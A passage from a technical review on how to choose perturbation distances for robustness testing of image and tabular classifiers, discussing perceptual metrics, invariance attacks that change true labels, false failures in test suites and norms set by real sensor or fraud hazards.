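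Ghazanfari and colleagues then used R-LPIPS to limit attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained against LPIPS-limited attacks. The best of these networks kept 26.6% accuracy under one LPIPS-limited attack but only 4.3% under the R-LPIPS version, with both limits set at 0.5. Since R-LPIPS gives smaller distances to the same small changes, a limit of 0.5 may allow larger changes under R-LPIPS than under LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues described the changes as invisible but did not test this on people, so the drop could come from a looser limit as well as from a better distance.

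A proof would give more assurance than training. The same group, in Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), *LipSim*, started from DreamSim, a distance that combines features from three large networks. DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of comparisons, but an attack with an L2 limit of 2 reduced this to 0.9%. LipSim instead uses a network built to be 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output can never move further, in L2, than its input does. It scales every output f(x) to length 1 and defines the distance between pictures x and z as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between f(x) and f(z). For any change δ to x, the construction guarantees that

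|d(x + δ, z) − d(x, z)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

LipSim agreed with people on 85.6% of comparisons, less often than DreamSim, but still agreed on 72.2% under the attack with a limit of 2. The 72.2% is a test result. The inequality can't guarantee it, because cosine distances only run from 0 to 2, so the inequality rules out nothing once the L2 size of the change reaches 2. For smaller changes, the proofs guaranteed that one version of LipSim would agree with people on 66.4% of comparisons at an L2 radius of 0.14, and on 23.5% at 0.42.

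The guarantee for a distance meant to replace pixel norms therefore still holds only within an L2 ball. Moving the stroke by one pixel is a change of 6.3 in L2, so the guarantee does not cover it.

### What a tester needs people to judge

The human studies asked four different questions:

| Study | What people saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | One picture, without its original | Which of ten labels fits |
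| Fezza and colleagues | The original and the altered picture side by side | How annoying the change is |
| Sen and colleagues | The original, then a gradually stronger change | When the change becomes visible |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Two pictures, one after the other | Whether they are the same |

A tester who wants a new picture to keep its seed's label needs an answer to the first question. Visible changes often don't affect the label, so a limit based on visibility would discard many valid tests. Whether any distance could track the label is a separate problem. The other three questions are relevant to a security tester who expects someone to inspect the pictures, although Sen and colleagues point out that a real inspector may not have the original for comparison.

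Some attackers do not need to hide the change. Sharif and colleagues mention pictures that look meaningless or harmless to people but that a network classifies as street signs. Laidlaw and colleagues leave visible patches out of their threat model, even though a patch can fool a network without changing what the picture shows. A tester worried about stickers on road signs would do better to limit the area of the change, which is closer to L0 than to any measure of visibility.

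For other inputs, nobody looks at the change. For the drone network that Gopinath and colleagues tested, for example, a sensible limit on the change to each input depends on how accurate the aircraft's sensors are.

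## Whether any distance could match the correct label

A tester who gives each altered picture the label of the original would ideally use a distance that tracks the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. More experiments will therefore not reveal a perfect norm, although one norm could still be better than another.

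### A perfect distance would solve the task

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. For handwritten digits, a neat 3 would have to be closer to the messiest 3 than to any 5.

A tester who had such a distance could classify any digit in three steps:

1. Store one labelled picture of each digit, ten in all.
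2. Measure the distance from the new picture to each of the ten.
3. Answer with the label of the closest one.

If the new picture shows a 3, the stored 3 is closer than the other nine stored pictures, so the answer is always right. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define an aligned distance as 0 between two pictures that the classifier labels the same and 1 between two that it labels differently. Solving either problem therefore solves the other.

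A tester with an aligned distance would not need the network under test, because they could label any picture by comparing it with ten stored pictures, one for each label. A distance built from an imperfect classifier would contain that classifier's mistakes. If the tester built it from the network under test, they would never find a failure, because two pictures would count as close only if the network gave them the same label.

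No norm is aligned. Suppose a picture of a 3 fades into a picture of an 8 in 100 equal steps, and people stop seeing a 3 at step 51. Under L1, L2 or L∞, picture 50 is closer to picture 51, which no longer looks like a 3, than to picture 48, which still does. Under L0 the two distances are equal, which also fails because alignment requires the picture with the same label to be closer.

### The same change on a different picture

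*Adversarial Robustness Curves* gives another reason why no norm can match human perception. A norm measures only the perturbation δ, so it gives δ the same size whichever seed it is added to. But how easily people notice a change depends on the picture it is added to.

Whether a change alters the correct label also depends on the image. Adding a few bright pixels to the left of a 3 can close its gaps and make it an 8, but adding the same pixels to a 6 may only thicken the stroke already on its left side.

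This argument covers every norm, including those that weight some pixels more than others. It does not cover SSIM or LPIPS, which depend on both pictures, not just the difference between them. A tester can also partly avoid the problem by choosing a separate radius for each seed. For example, an L∞ change of 0.1 can erase a dim digit with a brightness of 0.2 on a black background, but leaves a white digit clear. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that a picture's contrast is related to whether an attack within a given limit can change its correct label.

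### Changing the correct label inside the ball

An invariance attack is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial attack. It changes an input's correct label but not the network's output, while staying within the norm limit. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

Their L0 program starts from a test picture, such as an 8, and searches training pictures of other digits, which it may rotate, shift, shear or resize, for the one that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, perhaps a 3. It then groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries changing only some of them, and uses a generative network to select the result most like a real 3. This halves the number of changed pixels on average. The L∞ program is simpler and moves every pixel towards the target picture as far as the limit allows. Neither program uses the network under test.

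Tramèr and colleagues made 100 MNIST pictures with each program setting, and one of them also edited 50 pictures by hand. They asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit:

| Norm and size of change | Made by | Correct label changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% |
| L0, about 26 pixels | Program | 55% |
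| L∞, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L∞, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L∞, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

A change within an L∞ limit of 0.4 cannot fully erase a white stroke, but it can dim the stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which leaves little contrast. The hand edits succeeded, which shows that the program missed many possible label changes.

The table does not show that L0 is less safe than L∞. Nobody established that changing 26 pixels is equivalent to a brightness change of 0.3, and the L0 program used a more sophisticated search. The L0 counts also contain an error, because 55 pictures with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement add up to 107, not 100.

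### False failures and rewards for insensitivity

A test suite that uses inherited labels grades answers to these pictures wrongly. If a 3 has become a 5, the suite fails a network that correctly answers 5 and passes one that answers 3. On the 100 program-made pictures at an L∞ distance of 0.4, a network that always agreed with people would score at most 63%, while one that never changed its answer would score 100%.

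One real network provably gives at least 87% of MNIST test pictures their original label under any L∞ perturbation up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues found that it gave the original label to 96 of the 100 pictures but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but many of these pictures no longer matched their original label.

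The next table compares three networks. "Usual score" means robust accuracy against ordinary attacks, judged by the original labels. "Agreement" is the share of successful invariance attacks for which the network gave the new label people chose.

| Network | L∞, 0.3: usual score | L∞, 0.3: agreement | L0, 25 pixels: usual score | L0, about 26 pixels: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
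| Trained on L∞ attacks | 92% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Trained on L2 attacks | 1% | 5% | 40% | 27% |

For each norm, the network with the highest usual score agreed with people least. The relationship is not exact, because agreement also fell where the usual score hardly rose, as with the L2-trained network under L∞. The L∞ agreement figures come from only 21 pictures, so 33% is seven pictures.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues found a similar pattern in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). Training an MNIST network on L∞ attacks of radius 0.3 raised its usual robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9% but cut its agreement with people on invariance examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example at once, with labels chosen by people, gave 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% agreement. The conflict between the two measures is therefore partly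 a result of the training method.

Tramèr and colleagues use invented data to show how a network can score well for the wrong reason. In a simplified version, the correct label is the sign of one feature, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in nearly all the collected data, but only by coincidence. L∞ perturbations of up to 0.99 cannot change the sign of the second feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature keeps the same answer and scores nearly 100%. A classifier that uses the first feature is always right, but it scores 0% because the perturbation can change the correct label while the usual score still expects the original one. The usual score therefore ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order.

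A different score would avoid this mistake. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) distinguishes three ways to judge a network's answer to an altered input: comparing it with the network's earlier answer, the original label, or the correct label after the change. Only the third counts the network as right for changing its answer when the correct label changes. The paper mostly uses the other two because the new correct label is usually unknown.

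False failures also occur in the output of ordinary testing tools. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to label failures from five tools. Among DLFuzz's failures that people could recognise and agree on, 99% of handwritten digits and 95% of ImageNet photographs kept their original label, but only 50% of house numbers did. Across all five tools, the average for house numbers was 38%. The house-number pictures are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits. Every seed showed a 5, so other seeds could give different results. A distance limit that seems safe on one set of pictures may be unsafe on another.

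Replacing the norm with a generative network does not solve the problem. Sinvad, one such tool in the same study, kept the original label in only 9% of its house-number failures. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), people accepted only 11 of 25 generated MNIST failures as valid examples of their class. Keeping the generator closer to typical pictures raised that share to at most 80%.

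### Label changes at the usual CIFAR-10 radius

L∞ attacks can change an image's correct label even at limits well below the 0.3 and 0.4 used on MNIST, according to Addepalli and colleagues. They judged that attacks on CIFAR-10 do not change the label at 8/255, sometimes change it at 16/255 (about 0.06), and often change it at 32/255. At 16/255, for example, one attack made a frog look partly like a deer.

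The result also depended on the attack. Attacks that followed the gradients of a robust network tended to add features of another class, while random-search attacks within the same perturbation limit did not. Addepalli and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of image with the perceptual distance LPIPS. It failed when computed with an ordinary AlexNet but worked well with one trained on adversarial examples.

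Tests of a stronger network showed that even changes within 8/255 can alter a picture's correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood AutoAttack on 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions of the 2,629 pictures it got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of these, or 28%, as invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. Some of the invalid pictures were merely unclear, but for 39% of them, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

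Removing the invalid pictures raised the network's score to 79.49%. This correction is one-sided, because nobody checked the altered pictures that the network still gave their original labels. Some of those labels may have become wrong too, and removing those pictures would lower the score. All three people were members of the research team, so an independent group might classify the pictures differently.

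The share of false failures may grow as networks improve. An attack can fool a weak network with a meaningless pattern, but fooling a robust one may require making the picture look like the wrong class. Two pictures in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) fit this explanation. Attacks within 8/255 made a robust network classify a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and a lecture audience mostly gave the same answers as the network. The audience chose from a short list of classes, and two pictures are too few to estimate how often this happens.

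Fort also found that another team's program had exceeded its stated limit. Each of its 20 rounds could change the previous round's result by as much as 8/255, so the total change could reach 160/255. A tester can catch this mistake by measuring how far each finished input is from its original seed.

### What the lemma leaves open

The lemma rules out a perfect distance but does not rank imperfect ones. Suppose a tester has 1,000 altered pictures, of which 900 have kept their labels and 100 have not. A limit in one norm admits 495 of the 900 and 5 of the 100, while a limit in another admits 360 and 40. The first limit is better because it gives more valid tests and fewer false ones, although neither norm is aligned.

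Testers also need much less than alignment, which is a condition on every pair of inputs. To reuse a seed's label, they need only the inputs within ε of the seed to share it. Any true norm can meet this condition at a small enough radius, unless the seed lies on the border between two classes. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* accepts small norm balls as a starting point for this reason. If people cannot see any change in the ball, every failure found there would also count under a perfect measure of perception, though that measure might reveal more failures outside the ball.

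A small radius excludes many valid tests. Moving the upright stroke of a 1 sideways by one pixel, as in the earlier example, changes 40 pixels completely but does not change the label. The successful L0 attacks by Tramèr and colleagues changed only about 26 pixels, and some of their L∞ edits changed the label without altering any pixel by more than 0.4. In all four norms, the harmless shift is larger than some changes that alter the label of an MNIST digit, so a single limit that included the shift would also include those changes.

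Training on small changes can also affect how a network handles larger ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained on L∞ changes of less than 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on the invariance examples the researchers had made. A tester may therefore need to have people label some larger changes and check the network on those separately.

### A norm fixed by a stated hazard

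A tester who knows what will disturb the inputs can choose a norm that describes the disturbance, even if that norm does not match human perception. If a camera may develop up to five dead pixels, an L0 limit of 5 fits. If each reading from a sensor may be off by up to 1%, L∞ fits, because it allows every reading to be off by that much at once.

Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, give an example from car engines. Their small network estimates how much fuel an engine has received from a series of readings by one sensor and a single reading by another. From the noise they had observed, they allowed an error of 1% in each reading of the first sensor and 0.1% in the reading of the second. With readings scaled to run from 0 to 1, the limits are:

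|δᵢ| ≤ 0.01 for each reading of the first sensor
|δᵢ| ≤ 0.001 for the reading of the second sensor

This is an L∞ limit in which each reading has its own unit. The correct answer stays the same throughout the region because a measurement error does not change how much fuel went in. The average relative errors of two versions of the network were:

| Training | No added noise | Random noise | Worst noise found by an attack | Proven maximum |
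|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| Robust | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% |

Knowing the hazard is enough to choose the norm and the radius, but not to choose between testing random and worst-case noise. The ordinary network is more accurate under random noise, but the robust one is far better under worst-case noise. Wong and colleagues accept that an engine may never encounter the worst case, but they wanted a guarantee because fuel estimates affect safety.

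*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that Airbus was developing to recognise objects while an aircraft taxis. It tested noise, brightness and contrast separately, and found the network much more vulnerable to noise. If noise means that every pixel may change independently by up to ε (an L∞ limit), this result follows partly from the definition, because brightening the whole picture by ε is one of the permitted noise patterns. Testing brightness separately is still useful, since an L∞ failure may come from a noise pattern that changing light would never produce.

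Some inputs need limits that no single radius can express. For aircraft collision avoidance, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives each input its own range, such as 0 to 500 miles per hour for an attacking aircraft's speed. Unlike a sensor error, a change in speed changes the actual situation, so the right manoeuvre may change too. The tester therefore has to state which answers are acceptable across the range and cannot assume that the correct answer for a seed input applies throughout.

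Financial records raise a similar problem. If a record contains a payment's amount and the device that sent it, an L2 distance over the raw values would depend on whether the amount was in dollars or cents. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for networks that classify such records, uses L2 but states that there is no clear reason to prefer one measure over another.

Fraud researchers have proposed two measures based on the hazard. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) uses a custom norm that reflects how many important fields, such as those human staff usually check, have changed and by how much. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) limits what the changes cost the fraudster, on the grounds that a fraudster need not keep a record similar to the original. Such a cost may not be a norm. A norm gives a change and its reverse the same size,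 but a fraudster can make an account older by waiting and cannot make it younger.

The choice of distance can affect a test's conclusions. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, warns that results may reflect the testing protocol more than the model's robustness. When a protocol is based on a hazard, people outside the testing team can at least check the facts behind it, such as a sensor's error or the price of a stolen account.

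Someone still has to decide which hazards to include and how severe they may be. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems for regulators, argues that engineering alone cannot determine the radius. It recommends that regulators and developers set the radius together, based on the inputs they expect the system to receive in use.
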